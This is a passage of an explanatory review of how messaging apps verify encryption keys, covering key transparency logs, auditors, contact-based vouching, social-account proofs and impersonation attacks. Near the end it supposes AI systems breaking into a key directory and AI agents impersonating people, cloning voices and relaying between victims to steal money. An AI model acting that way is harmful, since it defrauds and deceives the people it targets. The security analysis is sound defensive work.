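That is as much data as 960 characters of plain text, and a second billion users would add only 32 bytes. Working systems send more because they also hide other users' details and prove that no newer key exists. In *OPTIKS*, Len, Chase and colleagues (2024) found that the complete answer for a user who had only ever had one key grew from 5.1 KB to 6.4 KB as the directory grew from 1 million to 64 million keys.

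The server must also be unable to list Bob twice. If his entry could sit anywhere in the tree, Mallory could store his real key in one place and a false key in another, then show Bob the first and Alice the second. Both proofs would lead to the same root. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) prevents this with a prefix tree, in which the entry's label decides its position. The label is a string of bits that determines the path from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Each label therefore has only one possible place, and the server can also prove that a place is empty.

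The server first scrambles the labels with a verifiable random function to protect privacy. Only the server can compute the function, but anyone can check that the result is correct. A proof about Bob then doesn't reveal whose entries are next to his.

Every time the directory changes, the server stores the new root and the time in a second Merkle tree that serves as a log. It then signs the log's own root, and the signed value is called the tree head. A consistency proof, which is another short list of hashes, shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged, so the server can add entries but can't rewrite old ones.

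### Why owners and auditors both have to check

Suppose Mallory has taken over the directory and wants Alice to use a false key for Bob. If Mallory puts the false key in the public tree, Bob's phone can catch her, because it looks up his entry from time to time and compares the keys there with the ones it created.

Mallory might therefore keep two trees, and show Alice one with the false key and Bob one with the real key. Every proof works, because each phone checks its answer against the tree that Mallory has shown it. This is a split view. Alice and Bob could expose it by comparing tree heads, but their messages travel through the server that Mallory controls. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026), in *Fortress*, point out that existing systems therefore depend on something outside the server, such as a public bulletin board, a blockchain or auditors who compare what they have received. (They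 propose using people's own contacts instead, though so far only on the assumption that every user is always online.)

An auditor follows the log, checks that each new version only adds to the last, and signs one tree head at each step. Phones reject a tree head without the auditor's signature, so Mallory can't maintain two trees unless the auditor signs both. Anyone who sees two different tree heads for the same moment, both signed by the company, can verify that the company's server showed people different directories.

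Auditors can't tell whether a key is really Bob's. Yen notes that a false entry looks legitimate to them if Mallory adds it in the proper way. Only Bob's phone can detect that the entry is false, and only the auditors can ensure that his phone and Alice's receive the same entry.

Mallory could still add the false key, wait for Alice's phone to fetch it, and restore the real one before Bob's phone next checks his entry. Alice's phone therefore has to check the entry again later for changes. If it has changed, Alice has to ask Bob through another channel whether he has got a new phone.

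### Four designs and their storage bills

The principle has changed little since CONIKS appeared in 2015. Most later work has focused on making it efficient enough for billions of users.

CONIKS publishes a new tree at every update and keeps each user's key in the same place. Bob's phone has to check every tree, because a false key might have appeared in any of them. If the company publishes a tree every hour, a phone that has been off for 30 days has 720 to check.

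SEEMless (2019) keeps all of Bob's keys, past and present, in a single growing tree, under labels such as "Bob, version 1" and "Bob, version 2". His phone can check the whole history in the latest tree. A second tree lists the keys that are out of date. To show that version 2 is current, the server proves that version 2 is in the first tree and not in the second. But the server never deletes anything and also stores past states of the trees.

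Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2023), three of whom worked for WhatsApp's owner, Meta, describe in *Parakeet* an auditable directory designed to work at WhatsApp's scale. The server records when it added each entry, so it no longer needs the directory's past states. It can also delete very old keys, but it first has to mark a key for deletion and then wait while users' phones check that the mark is justified. Otherwise, it could delete Bob's current key, pass off an older one as the latest, and put the current key back before his phone noticed.

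Parakeet also replaces the bulletin board with a group of witnesses, who sign each new version of the directory. With four witnesses, a version needs three signatures, and the system tolerates one dishonest witness. Two conflicting versions would need six signatures from four witnesses, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both. At most one of them is dishonest, so the server can't get both versions signed. (In general, 3*f* + 1 witnesses can tolerate *f* dishonest ones if every version needs 2*f* + 1 signatures.)

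OPTIKS (2024) removes the tree of outdated keys. To show that version 2 is current, the server proves that version 2 is in the tree and version 3 is not. As long as Bob keeps the same key, his phone only has to confirm that there is still no version 3. The company can also start a fresh tree every month or so, copy in only the current keys, and delete all but the last two trees. But a phone that stays off for a whole period may miss a false key, because the record of it is deleted before the phone reconnects.

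Published estimates of the storage these systems need differ by a factor of about 30:

| Source | Design | What the estimate assumes | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malvai and colleagues | SEEMless | WhatsApp's first year, with about 10 million new keys a day | 27 TB |
| Malvai and colleagues | Parakeet | 1 billion users with one key each | 0.85 TB |
| Song and Kwon | SEEMless and Parakeet | 1 billion users with four keys each | 26.9 TB |
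| Song and Kwon | OPTIKS | 1 billion users with four keys each | 13.4 TB |

Song and Kwon's estimates of how much memory a directory needs are probably high. They filled an open-source library based on SEEMless and Parakeet with random phone numbers and found that each entry took up about 6.7 KB, so four billion entries would need 26.9 TB. They halved this to get 13.4 TB for OPTIKS, which has one tree where the others have two. Malvai and colleagues measured less than 1 KB per user in a database. Even with four keys for each user, this would come to about 3.4 TB, an eighth of the 26.9 TB. In Len and colleagues' own tests of OPTIKS, 67 million keys took up 32 GB in its most compact form, or about 2 TB for four billion.

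None of these amounts is large for a company with a billion users. Updating the directory quickly enough is harder. Adding 100,000 users to a SEEMless directory of 300,000 took Malvai and colleagues about 66 minutes, most of it spent writing to the database. Parakeet took about 19 minutes to add the same number to a larger directory. OPTIKS handled around 280 updates a second in a directory of 67 million keys. Malvai and colleagues estimate that WhatsApp would have 10 million new keys a day, an average of 116 a second, so OPTIKS is roughly fast enough, though WhatsApp's directory would be many times bigger.

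### What companies now use

By 2024 three large services had deployed key transparency, according to Len and colleagues. WhatsApp based its system on SEEMless and Parakeet. Apple based iMessage's system, Contact Key Verification, on CONIKS. Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, combined ideas from all three designs. Proton claims that a false key for an email address will always lead to a warning, and that users get security similar to that of comparing keys by hand.

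WhatsApp has an outside auditor, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare announced that it was verifying WhatsApp's audit proofs and argued that, as an independent third party, it could offer stronger reassurance (The Express Tribune, *WhatsApp teams up with Cloudflare to improve key transparency for encrypted chats*, October 2024).

Signal followed on 11 August 2026 with automatic key verification. Yen compares its log to a ledger in a post office, where a clerk adds a page for every change of address. To find Bob's latest entry, Alice's phone starts in the middle of the ledger, uses an index to see which half the entry is in, and repeats this with the remaining half. Even with a billion pages, this takes at most 30 steps. Bob's phone follows the same route when it checks his entry. It therefore examines the pages that Alice's phone will rely on and can skip the rest.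 (In practice the server does the searching and sends back the relevant pages with proofs.)

Bob's phone checks his own entry automatically, but Alice has to start her check of it by opening his safety number and tapping "Verify automatically". If the check succeeds, she sees a green tick and the words "Encryption verified".

The check also needs Bob's phone number. According to Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?*, Alice's phone may have it because she found him by number, because he is in her address book and discoverable by number, or because he made his number visible. The check may not work if they connected through a username, if Bob has changed his number, or if the clock on Alice's phone is wrong. Signal tells users to compare safety numbers in these cases. The people left out may include some with the most reason to fear a targeted attack, such as a source who contacts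 a journalist by username to keep a phone number private.

Yen names two outside auditors, Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits (2026) explains that Signal runs a third, and that the app requires all three to have endorsed the log within the past seven days. One honest auditor is therefore enough to stop a split view from lasting. But the check would also fail for everyone if any one auditor went offline for more than a week. Trail of Bits does the work unpaid and wrote its auditing software from scratch instead of using the version that Signal publishes, so the two are less likely to contain the same mistake.

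These companies built their systems before there was a common standard. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, is still preparing one. McMillion and Linker's draft of the protocol reached version 06 on 2 November 2026 and expires on 6 May 2027 unless they replace it. It is still a working document, and has grown from 60 pages in April to 80. A companion document on the architecture is further along. IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)* lists its April version as having the group's agreement and awaiting the write-up for the next stage. Signal built its server from an earlier draft of the protocol and then adapted it.

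### Is it as good as comparing safety numbers?

Yen claims that the checks by users, their contacts and the auditors "together provide the same assurance as manually verifying safety numbers". They probably give most people more assurance, since most would otherwise check nothing. The automatic checks also don't depend on recognising anyone's voice, unlike comparing safety numbers over the phone.

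The claim is too strong for two people who would otherwise have compared numbers in person, because they would have discovered a false key on the spot, while key transparency may take days. Trail of Bits calculates that a fully malicious server could maintain a split view for up to a week before apps began to show warnings. That is long enough to read a confidential conversation or change the bank details in a message.

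The warning is also easy to overlook. If the app finds an unexpected key in the user's own entry, it displays "Automatic Key Verification is currently unavailable for your device". Trail of Bits notes that users see the same warning when the app can't verify the log, and that the feature can be unavailable for other reasons. Signal tells users that a missing or changed verification status doesn't mean that someone has compromised the chat. This advice is reasonable because the cause will nearly always be harmless, but it gives the rare victim little reason to investigate.

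Another gap is that Alice's phone doesn't compare the key it is using for Bob with the log unless she taps the button. Bob's phone automatically checks what the log lists for him, but Mallory could leave the log correct and send Alice a different key. Bob's phone and all three auditors would then find nothing wrong. Signal could close this gap by having the app check every contact in the background, or at least those whose phone numbers it has.

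Automatic verification also requires users to trust that an auditor is honest, which two people who scan each other's safety numbers don't have to do. Yen accepts that some users will prefer scanning, and they can turn the automatic check off.

The delay matters much less if Mallory attacks many people at once. Suppose she substitutes keys for 500 users, and each of them has only a 1% chance of finding out before she restores the real key. If those chances are independent, the probability that nobody finds out is:

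0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

One person who noticed an unexpected key change and investigated it could alert everyone else. Key transparency is therefore better at preventing mass surveillance or mass impersonation through the directory than at protecting one carefully chosen target. The same would apply if an AI system had broken into the directory and was rewriting thousands of conversations.

Malvai and colleagues expect detection to deter a dishonest server. This makes sense for the company running the server, because evidence that WhatsApp or Signal had given out false keys would do lasting damage to its reputation. But the prospect of auditors finding the false keys a week later may not deter an intruder who wants one large payment.

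### A correct entry for the wrong person

Key transparency guarantees that everyone sees the same key for a given name or number. Len and colleagues show that this can give little protection if people have the wrong name for a contact. In their example, Alice and Bob have the usernames alice and bob, but a dishonest server tells Alice that Bob is called bobfake and tells Bob that Alice is called alicefake. The server controls both false accounts, so the key that everyone sees for bobfake isn't Bob's. Alice's phone monitors alice and Bob's monitors bob, so neither detects anything wrong.

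Len and colleagues conclude that people need to know each other by names they can recognise and pass on outside the app, such as phone numbers or email addresses, rather than by the internal codes that many services use. This prevents a dishonest server from quietly inventing names, but it doesn't stop a scammer from opening a lookalike account with a new number and persuading Bob that Alice has changed hers. The log contains the scammer's key, which is the correct key for the new number. If the scammer makes that number visible, Bob can run Signal's automatic check, which will show "Encryption verified" even though he is talking to an impostor.

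Account takeover has a similar result. Malvai and colleagues trust the server to decide who may change an entry, and assume that it can let people back into their accounts after they lose a phone. If a thief gets through that process and registers Bob's number on another phone, the server records a new key for Bob, just as it would if Bob had changed phones himself. The auditors sign the update, and the automatic check confirms that Alice has the right key for Bob's number.

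The log might at least help Bob discover some thefts. Where each linked device has its own key, as in WhatsApp, a thief who links a laptop to the account adds a key that the log can record. Len and colleagues already expect users to recognise changes to their own entries, and suggest letting them attach notes such as "added new laptop". An app could show Bob this history and ask him about any change without a note. A stricter design, ELEKTRA, requires one of the user's existing devices to sign each change, which makes it harder for the server to add a device in secret. This would help much less against phishing, where the scammer tricks the owner into approving the change.

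Abandoned accounts cause a different problem, because nobody monitors them. If Bob stops using the app, a dishonest company could give his account a new key and write to Alice in his name. Len and colleagues propose a list of retired accounts that the server can add to but never shorten. But if Bob retires a phone number this way and his phone company later gives it to someone else, the new owner can't use it to open an account. If he doesn't retire it, the new owner gets a valid entry in the directory, and Alice's address book may still list the number as Bob's.

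Defenders of key transparency reply that its purpose is to deal with a dishonest or compromised directory, so it is unfair to judge it as a defence against fraud. Signal warns on its help page that the feature "does not verify real-world identity and does not prevent impersonation or account compromise", and that someone can still pretend to be another person, brand or service. The reply is a good one, because users who no longer have to worry about the directory have one less thing to check, and millions of people can have that protection without learning what a key is.

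## The case for letting contacts and social accounts vouch for a key

Suppose Alice has just added Bob to her contacts, and several of her friends have been messaging him for years. Their phones already hold a key for him. If the directory gives Alice a different one, any of those friends could tell her, without anyone having to arrange a meeting or trust a company. Bob may also have a public account that Alice has followed for a long time. If he links his key to it, a false key from the directory won't match the linked one.

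The argument for this approach is that people have already done the hard work of identifying each other, so software only has to pass on what they know. The approach also suits people who know each other only online. In *SOAP*, Linker and Basin (2024) imagine a user who admires the work of Alice123, a programmer on the code-sharing site GitHub whom they have never met. The user needs some assurance that the messages come from whoever runs the GitHub account, but doesn't need to know Alice123's face or legal name.

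### PGP's web of trust

The oldest version of the idea comes from PGP, an email encryption program whose creator, Phil Zimmermann, wanted to avoid a central authority. If Alice has checked Bob's key, she signs it with her own. Carol trusts Alice's judgement, so she can accept Bob's key without meeting him, and Dave may accept it through a longer chain. These signatures form a web of trust. *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, notes that small groups could start using it quickly, with no bureaucracy.

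The web of trust stayed small because it was too much work for users, who had to decide whether to trust each new key and manage their collection of keys by hand. An early measurement, *Macro- and micro-structure of trust networks*, found that the web consisted of many clusters, the largest with about 10,000 keys. *Authcoin* (2016) reports that about 40% of the email addresses in the web no longer worked, which casts doubt on the signatures attached to them. It also points out that anyone can create many keys that sign each other and look like a circle of friends. *Authcoin* concludes that the web is worthless except where it reflects direct trust between people.

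A signature also doesn't show that a person has only one name. In an example from *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), a man whose friends have signed his key as "Charlie" may hold other keys as "Dave" and "Eve", signed by different people. This hardly matters when the message comes from an old friend, but it matters more when a stranger's only credential is that other people have vouched for him.

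### Asking Carol about Bob without naming him

Song and Kwon's DKVE removes the manual work. Alice's phone gets Bob's key from the directory, then checks in the background whether her other contacts have the same key. A plain query to Carol, one of those contacts, would reveal that Alice is in touch with Bob. If Carol's phone sent back its whole contact list instead, Alice would learn everyone Carol knows. DKVE uses two cryptographic tools to avoid both problems.

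The first is an oblivious pseudorandom function. Carol's phone picks a secret number *k* for scrambling names. Alice's phone ends up with Bob's name scrambled by *k*, but Carol's phone doesn't learn which name it was and Alice's doesn't learn *k*. The simplest version uses the same arithmetic as Diffie–Hellman. Alice's phone converts Bob's name into a number *x* and picks a random number *r*:

Alice sends *xʳ*

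Carol returns (*xʳ*)*ᵏ*

Alice undoes *r* and is left with *xᵏ*

Because *r* is random, the number that Carol's phone sees could have come from any name. (Song and Kwon's prototype uses a different construction, designed for large batches of names, with the same result.)

The second tool is an oblivious key-value store. Carol's phone scrambles every name in her contact list with *k* and packs the scrambled names and their public keys into one block of data. If Alice's phone looks up *xᵏ*, it gets the key Carol holds for Bob, or random bytes if Carol doesn't know Bob. Real keys start with a fixed seven-byte tag so that the phone can tell the difference, and random bytes have a 1 in 2⁵⁶ chance of starting with the same tag.

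Because Carol's phone must scramble each of Alice's guesses, it can limit how many names she asks about. Without the scrambling, Alice could test every possible phone number against the block on her own until she had Carol's whole contact list. Carol still learns that Alice has her as a contact, and Alice can roughly estimate how many contacts Carol has.

### How many friends have to agree

Carol might lie, or Mallory might control her phone, so one answer isn't enough. DKVE uses a sequential probability ratio test, which keeps collecting answers until the evidence is strong enough either way. It needs three settings:

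- *α* is the acceptable chance of rejecting a true key.
- *β* is the acceptable chance of accepting a false one.
- *μ* is the largest share of Alice's contacts that she assumes to be malicious.

The phone keeps a running total *S*, which starts at zero. After each answer from a friend who knows Bob, it adds

log [ Pr(this answer, if the key is false) ÷ Pr(this answer, if the key is true) ]

It rejects the key when *S* reaches log [(1 − *β*) ÷ *α*] and accepts it when *S* falls to log [*β* ÷ (1 − *α*)]. While *S* is between those limits, it queries another friend.

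Take error limits of 1% (*α* = *β* = 0.01) and suppose a tenth of Alice's contacts are malicious (*μ* = 0.1). In Song and Kwon's model, honest friends report Bob's true key and malicious ones try to mislead her. If the directory's key is true, 90% of answers will match it. If it is false, only the malicious 10% will. With natural logarithms:

each match adds log (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = −2.20

each mismatch adds log (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = +2.20

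limits: log (0.01 ÷ 0.99) = −4.60 and log (0.99 ÷ 0.01) = +4.60

Two matches bring the total to −4.39, just short of the limit, and a third brings it to −6.59. Alice's phone accepts the key as soon as matches lead mismatches by three, and rejects it as soon as mismatches lead by three. It can stop after three answers if they all agree, but needs at least five if one of the three disagrees. On average it needs 3.7 answers. Because a lead of three puts the total well past the limit, the chance of error is about 1 in 730 instead of 1 in 100.

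These figures depend on Bob's honest friends holding his true key, but most of them got their copy from the same directory as Alice. If Mallory has given everyone the same false key since the day Bob joined, Bob's honest friends will all confirm it. DKVE therefore needs some people to have checked Bob's key in person or against a public log, so that their phones can report a different key from the directory's.

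Key changes cause another problem. When Bob buys a new phone, his friends still hold his old key for a while and would raise a false alarm. In Song and Kwon's design, the server numbers and signs each version of a key, and Alice's phone ignores answers about older versions. But Mallory could label her false key as the newest version, and Alice's phone would then ignore the honest friends' answers. The test would run out of friends without reaching a decision. Alice's phone wouldn't accept the false key, but it would have to use another method because Bob's friends couldn't expose it.

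### Close friends and weak ties

Song and Kwon used data from three real social networks to simulate someone joining the app and adding all their contacts at once. They assumed that 5% of contacts were malicious and worked with the server. They set *α* at 0.1% and *β* at 1%. At these settings, a phone needs a lead of two matches to accept a key and three mismatches to reject it.

| Network | Mutual friends who could answer (median) | No decision when the key is true | False keys caught |
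|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 41 | 1.3% | 97% |
| VKontakte (Russia) | 6 | 1.8% | 97% |
| Pokec (Slovakia) | 1 | 52.3% | 37% |

(The last column multiplies Song and Kwon's rate of reaching a decision by their rate of deciding correctly. Their text gives 52.3% as Pokec's success rate, but their results list it as the failure rate.)

When DKVE failed to catch a false key, it nearly always made no decision, so the app could still check the key in another way. DKVE wrongly accepted about 0.3% at most. It did poorly on Pokec because many links there are one-way follows or lead to commercial accounts, and because a typical pair of users has only one mutual friend, while the test needs at least two.

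The Facebook result probably overstates how well the system works. The data came from a survey of ten users and their social circles, who probably have unusually many friends in common. The data for the other two networks are biased the other way, because many users hid their friend lists and the simulation missed some of their mutual friends. A detection rate of 97% is plausible for a family, a workplace or a group of old friends, but not for two people who merely use the same app.

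DKVE also can't help with a newcomer's first contact, or with any two people who have no friends in common, since there is nobody to ask. A phone can't detect when more of its owner's contacts are malicious than assumed. Song and Kwon accept these limits and offer DKVE as a supplement to key transparency and manual checks. On the Facebook data, only about 1 key in 75 would need one of those other methods if the directory was honest. Checking a key took about 39 seconds and nearly 4 MB of uploads, which is acceptable for a task that runs in the background.

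All this addresses only key substitution. If a thief takes over Bob's account by registering Bob's number again, the phones of Bob's friends will fetch the thief's key and then confirm it. DKVE would reach no decision about a lookalike account with a new number, because none of Alice's friends would have that number. An app could still warn Alice that none of her friends knows this "Bob", which would make a scammer's story about a new phone less convincing. However, the real Bob would trigger the same warning on the day he changed his number.

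### Public accounts as witnesses

A public account can vouch for Bob even if he and Alice have no friends in common. Keybase, an encrypted messaging and file-sharing service, made this practical. In an example from Keybase's documentation, a user, Joe, signs a statement that he owns the Twitter account MrJoe and posts it on both Twitter and Keybase. Anyone can then check that the same person controls both accounts. According to oconnor663 in *Looking up public keys on public sites*, the statement includes Joe's username on each service, so a copy posted from a different Twitter account is not a valid proof.

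Keybase concedes in its documentation that the "same person" could be an attacker who has broken into both accounts. Elsewhere it ranks these proofs second to telling people in person. The proofs also have to be public, so everyone can see which accounts are linked. Relying on one company is another risk. Zoom bought Keybase, and the social network Mastodon later dropped support for Keybase's proofs because development had "stalled entirely", according to Mastodon's *proofs API methods*. Keyoxide continues the idea without a company like Keybase at the center. In Keyoxide's *Identity claims and proofs*, a user puts their key's fingerprint in an account's biography or in a post.

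Vaziripour, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *I Don't Even Have to Bother Them!*, built a similar check into a modified version of Signal. Bob links his social media accounts once, and the app posts his public key to them. Alice's app later shows her the accounts' profile pictures. She confirms that they are Bob's, and the app compares the keys for her. (For the study, the researchers kept the keys on a separate server, because social media companies would have had to approve an app that posted them.)

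The researchers tested it with 21 pairs of people. Linking accounts took two and a half minutes on average, and checking a contact took 34 seconds. Participants found it about as easy as scanning a code in person and easier than reading numbers out over the phone. But they trusted it least, giving it 3.7 out of 5 compared with 4.8 for scanning. Most linked only one account, nearly always Facebook, so an attacker would usually have needed to break into or imitate only that account. The study included no attacks, but Vaziripour and colleagues doubted that users "would spot a clever attack", since participants spent so little time looking at the profiles.

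### SOAP: signing a conversation with a login button

Linker and Basin avoid public posts by using OpenID Connect, the standard behind buttons such as "Log in with Microsoft". When someone clicks one of these buttons, Microsoft sends the website a signed token that identifies the user's account. SOAP gets Microsoft to sign a fingerprint of the conversation as well:

1. Bob's app takes the safety number for his chat with Alice, adds a random value called a salt, and hashes the two together. It places the result in a login request to Microsoft.
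2. Bob logs in. Microsoft returns a token that contains his account name and the hash, both covered by its signature.
3. Bob's app sends Alice the token and the salt through the chat.
4. Alice's app checks the signature, hashes its own safety number with the salt, and compares the results. If they match, it shows her Bob's Microsoft account name.

The salt keeps Microsoft from working out whom Bob is talking to. If Mallory is in the middle, the token Bob sends won't match Alice's safety number. To fake a match, Mallory would need Microsoft to sign Alice's number under Bob's account. Tricking Bob into clicking a login link wouldn't be enough, because his app discards the response to any request it didn't make.

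Linker and Basin used Tamarin, a program that searches for possible attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, to prove that the person who sends the messages also controls the account that Alice sees. The proof assumes that Bob's account, app and browser are secure and that Microsoft is honest. Bob can depend less on Microsoft by using several companies, since an impostor would then need to control his account at each one. Their modified version of Signal took about three weeks of one person's work to build and ran the check with two companies in under ten seconds.

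SOAP can also help with some account takeovers, which neither the key log nor mutual friends can do. Linker and Basin describe a breach at Twilio, which delivered Signal's text-message codes. The attackers used the codes to register other people's phone numbers, including a prominent journalist's. If the journalist had earlier proved control of a Microsoft and a GitLab account, a contact who saw the key change could have asked for the same proofs again, and someone who had only stolen a text message couldn't have supplied them. This works even if the contact didn't know the accounts before the first proof, since they only need to check that the accounts are the same the second time.

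It would have helped the son in Hong Kong much less, because when a thief links a device to an existing account, the app may give contacts no reason to ask for a new proof.

### When the directory chooses the accounts

The proof doesn't show that the Microsoft account belongs to the Bob Alice has in mind. Linker and Basin acknowledge that someone who has never seen an email address can't tell whose it is. Alatawi, Rahaman and Saxena (2026), in *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, developed an attack called SocFakeID that exploits this gap.

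Mallory controls the directory and gives Alice a false key for Bob. She also opens social media accounts with Bob's name and picture, posts the false key on them, and has the directory present them as his. Alice's app finds that the keys match because Mallory supplied both. Mallory doesn't have to break into any of Bob's accounts. Vaziripour and colleagues claimed that an attacker would need to compromise Signal's server and every social network involved, but they assumed that the server would show Alice the right accounts.

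Alatawi and colleagues set out a condition, identity binding integrity, that any such check must meet. Either the service honestly shows Bob's real accounts to Alice, or the screen contains at least one detail that Mallory can't copy or that Alice can compare with something she already knows about Bob.

The proof is short. Suppose Mallory can copy everything on the screen, and Alice knows nothing about Bob's accounts. The fake profile then looks exactly like the real one. However careful Alice is, she has to decide from the same information in both cases, so

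Pr(Alice accepts the fake) = Pr(Alice accepts the real one)

More pictures or more names won't help if Mallory can copy those too. Even if she can't copy everything, Alice can still overlook a detail that would have exposed the fake.

Social networks normally give each username to only one account, so an attacker usually can't copy a username exactly on the same site, although Alatawi and colleagues list usernames among the details that can be copied exactly. If Bob is @bobsmith, Mallory has to choose something like @bob_smith or use another site. Someone who knows Bob's username can use it to detect Mallory, but a stranger would still be fooled because she doesn't know which name is right. This matters most for SOAP, which shows usernames but no pictures.

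To test the attack, the researchers asked 30 people to judge whether profiles belonged to a contact called Bob. Most said they had good security skills, and 70% had or were studying for a graduate degree. Each completed 40 trials:

| What the app showed | Accepted as Bob | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Profile standing in for Bob's real one | 96.33% | 30.9 seconds |
| Fake with the same name and picture | 93.33% | 30.8 seconds |
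| Profile of somebody else | 2% | 12.9 seconds |

Participants rejected nearly all the profiles that belonged to other people, so they weren't accepting everything. They spent as long on the fakes as on the supposedly real accounts, and afterwards nobody reported suspecting the fakes. About a quarter of participants opened the linked accounts in every trial, and the researchers say the attack still succeeded at high rates in this group.

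The 93% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers also made the "real" accounts, and deliberately matched them with the fakes on everything the screen displayed. Participants could therefore have told them apart only by chance or by opening the accounts, and both the real and fake profiles were recently made. A friend's real account might have ten years of photographs and comments from people Alice knows. Alatawi and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that new professional contacts often have sparse accounts too.

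The app was a simulation, and 30 people is a small sample. The researchers estimate that the true success rate is between 78% and 99%. They expect less skilled users to do at least as badly. That is reasonable for strangers' accounts, but whether people know the contact matters more than their skill. The researchers analysed SOAP but did not test it, and the weakness they identify is largely the one Linker and Basin had already acknowledged.

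The attack also begins with a false key in the directory, which key transparency is meant to expose. Alatawi and colleagues therefore recommend recording the links between keys and social accounts in a public log, so that Bob's phone could detect an account he had never linked.

### Recognising an account and knowing it

Another experiment, *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* (Häring, Grohs and colleagues, 2024), tested SOAP on people who knew which account to expect. Participants played a whistleblower who has to send secret documents to three journalists over Signal. Participants had trustworthy business cards for the journalists, one of which listed the journalist's social media accounts. Everyone who replied as a journalist was an impostor, and some used close imitations of the real usernames, such as @AneBaler for @AnneBaler.

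With the first design, three of nine participants sent documents to an impostor because SOAP had misled them. The researchers then let users type in the expected username before asking for proof, and had the app mark anything else as wrong. With the new design, SOAP caused only one failure among 18 participants. That person tapped the button to mark a journalist as verified without reading the screen, and later didn't remember doing it.

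The groups were small, and the researchers changed several other things between the two rounds. Still, the result fits Alatawi and colleagues' condition. People do badly when they have to judge whether an account looks like Bob's, and much better when a phone compares its exact name with one they already have. Linker and Basin suggest taking the expected names from the phone's address book, so the app could check them automatically. But users would still need to get those names. One participant in Häring and colleagues' first round didn't know where to find a person's unique Facebook name, and few people carry a trustworthy card for everyone they might hear from.

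The web of trust's main weakness also appeared on a small scale in the first round. Two participants accepted one false journalist and then asked that person to confirm another journalist's safety number. The impostor confirmed it, and the participants then trusted people they had previously found suspicious.

AI makes both kinds of vouching easier to fake. SocFakeID needed only a copied name and picture. A more careful victim might look through the account's posts, but a language model and an image generator can produce those too. Alatawi and colleagues cite research by Mink and colleagues in which people accepted AI-generated LinkedIn profiles between 79% and 85% of the time. An AI system could also run dozens of invented acquaintances who follow each other and spend months getting to know the target. Song and Kwon argue that fake accounts can do little harm to DKVE because people add only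 contacts they already know. That protection weakens if users can come to feel they know an invented person.

Even with AI, Mallory has to steal the account that Alice has followed since 2015 before she can post from it or get Microsoft to sign a token for it. Better fakes therefore don't weaken a check against a particular account that Alice already knows, but they do weaken a check based on whether a profile seems genuine.

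In *People vs AI*, a March 2025 message to a cryptography mailing list, efc (2025) wondered whether the answer to AI might be a better web of trust, given how much easier software has become to use since PGP. In the same message, efc raised the problem of a thief breaking into your phone. Having more friends or accounts vouch for your key would not solve this, because the key on the phone would still be yours and their vouching would still be correct.

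## The case that keys prove the wrong thing

Suppose Bob gets a message from Alice asking him to lend her HK$50,000. His phone has held her public key for years, and they once compared safety numbers in person. Bob can be confident that the message came from a device that holds Alice's private key. But he wants to know whether Alice wrote it, whether her reason is true, and whether someone is forcing her to send it, none of which the key can prove.

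Critics of device keys argue that fraud takes place in this gap. Someone else may have the phone, a program may have written the message, or Alice may be lying. The gap also widens with time, because Bob's app keeps marking Alice as verified long after the lunch, whatever has happened to her phone since. *The End of Trust* (Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday, 2026) makes the same complaint about online identity checks in general. A platform checks an account when somebody opens it and then treats it as genuine indefinitely, even if a thief takes it over. The paper concludes that security systems should depend less on who is acting and more on what that person is trying to do.

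### Convincing a few people or reaching many

The argument starts from a choice that attackers had to make until recently, between convincing a few people and reaching many. A convincing impersonation took weeks of research into the target's job, friends and habits, and a second target took about as much work as the first. An attacker who wanted to reach thousands of people had to send them all much the same crude message.

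Many defences depended on convincing impersonation being expensive. Companies taught staff to look for bad grammar and generic greetings, which were common in scams because scammers wrote cheaply and in bulk. Calling a colleague back to confirm a request worked because defeating that check cost more than most attackers could expect to earn.

Zafar and colleagues argue that AI agents have removed the choice. An agent can collect public information about a target, build a persona to suit them, hold the conversation, take the money and use what it learns on the next target. In one of their scenarios, an agent poses as a recruiter and invites someone to an "AI-based video interview". The applicant talks to the camera at length, which gives the agent what it needs to imitate their face and voice without breaking into anything.

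The paper contains no experiments, and its claim that the cost of each further target approaches zero is probably too strong. Scammers still have to collect the money. The scammer in the Hong Kong case kept supplying new bank accounts, which cost something even if forged identity documents make them easier to open. But it is hard to dispute that the cost is falling, and that attackers can now afford a cloned voice and a well-researched story for victims who aren't rich.

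### The Infinite Impostor

Zafar and colleagues worry most about an attack they call the Infinite Impostor. An AI agent secretly relays messages between two people while posing as each of them to the other. In their example, Alice is letting a flat and Bob wants to rent one. The agent copies both profiles from the rental site, then writes to Alice as Bob and to Bob as Alice. It collects Bob's identity documents, his deposit or a fee for a background check. Alice doesn't know anyone has used her listing. The agent can run any number of these conversations at once.

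This example doesn't fit the definition very well. Zafar and colleagues say the impostor hijacks trust that already exists between two people, but this landlord and tenant have never dealt with each other. Bob trusts a profile on a website, and he has no earlier key of Alice's to compare with the one he gets.

Two friends whose phones already hold each other's true keys are much harder to deceive in this way. The agent can't read or write messages in their existing conversation, because it has neither friend's private key. It could message each friend from a new account, posing as the other and claiming to have changed number. But both would have to believe it, and the agent would have to keep them from using their old conversation while the deception lasted, since one message there could expose it.

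The agent could instead trick Bob into linking a device to his account. But messages from a linked device normally appear on the owner's phone as well, so it would struggle to show Alice one conversation and Bob another. It could also move the friends to phone calls or email, which the keys don't cover, or get onto one of their phones, where the keys wouldn't stop it.

Zafar and colleagues claim that no method of authenticating people can stop the Infinite Impostor, because the people at both ends are genuine. This is true of checks that cover only the person. If Alice asks to see Bob's passport, the agent between them asks Bob for it and forwards the picture. A check that also covers the conversation, such as a safety number or a SOAP proof, can stop the attack, because Bob's proof from his chat with the agent doesn't work in the agent's chat with Alice.

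The claim is therefore wrong for contacts who hold each other's keys and stay in the same chat, but it is nearly right for strangers, because Bob has no older key or account name to compare with the false Alice's.

### Judging the request instead of the sender

Zafar and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to identify the sender. They contrast it with "zero trust", a common approach in which a company's systems keep checking users' identities instead of trusting everyone inside the network. They argue that more frequent checks don't help if an attacker can pass them all.

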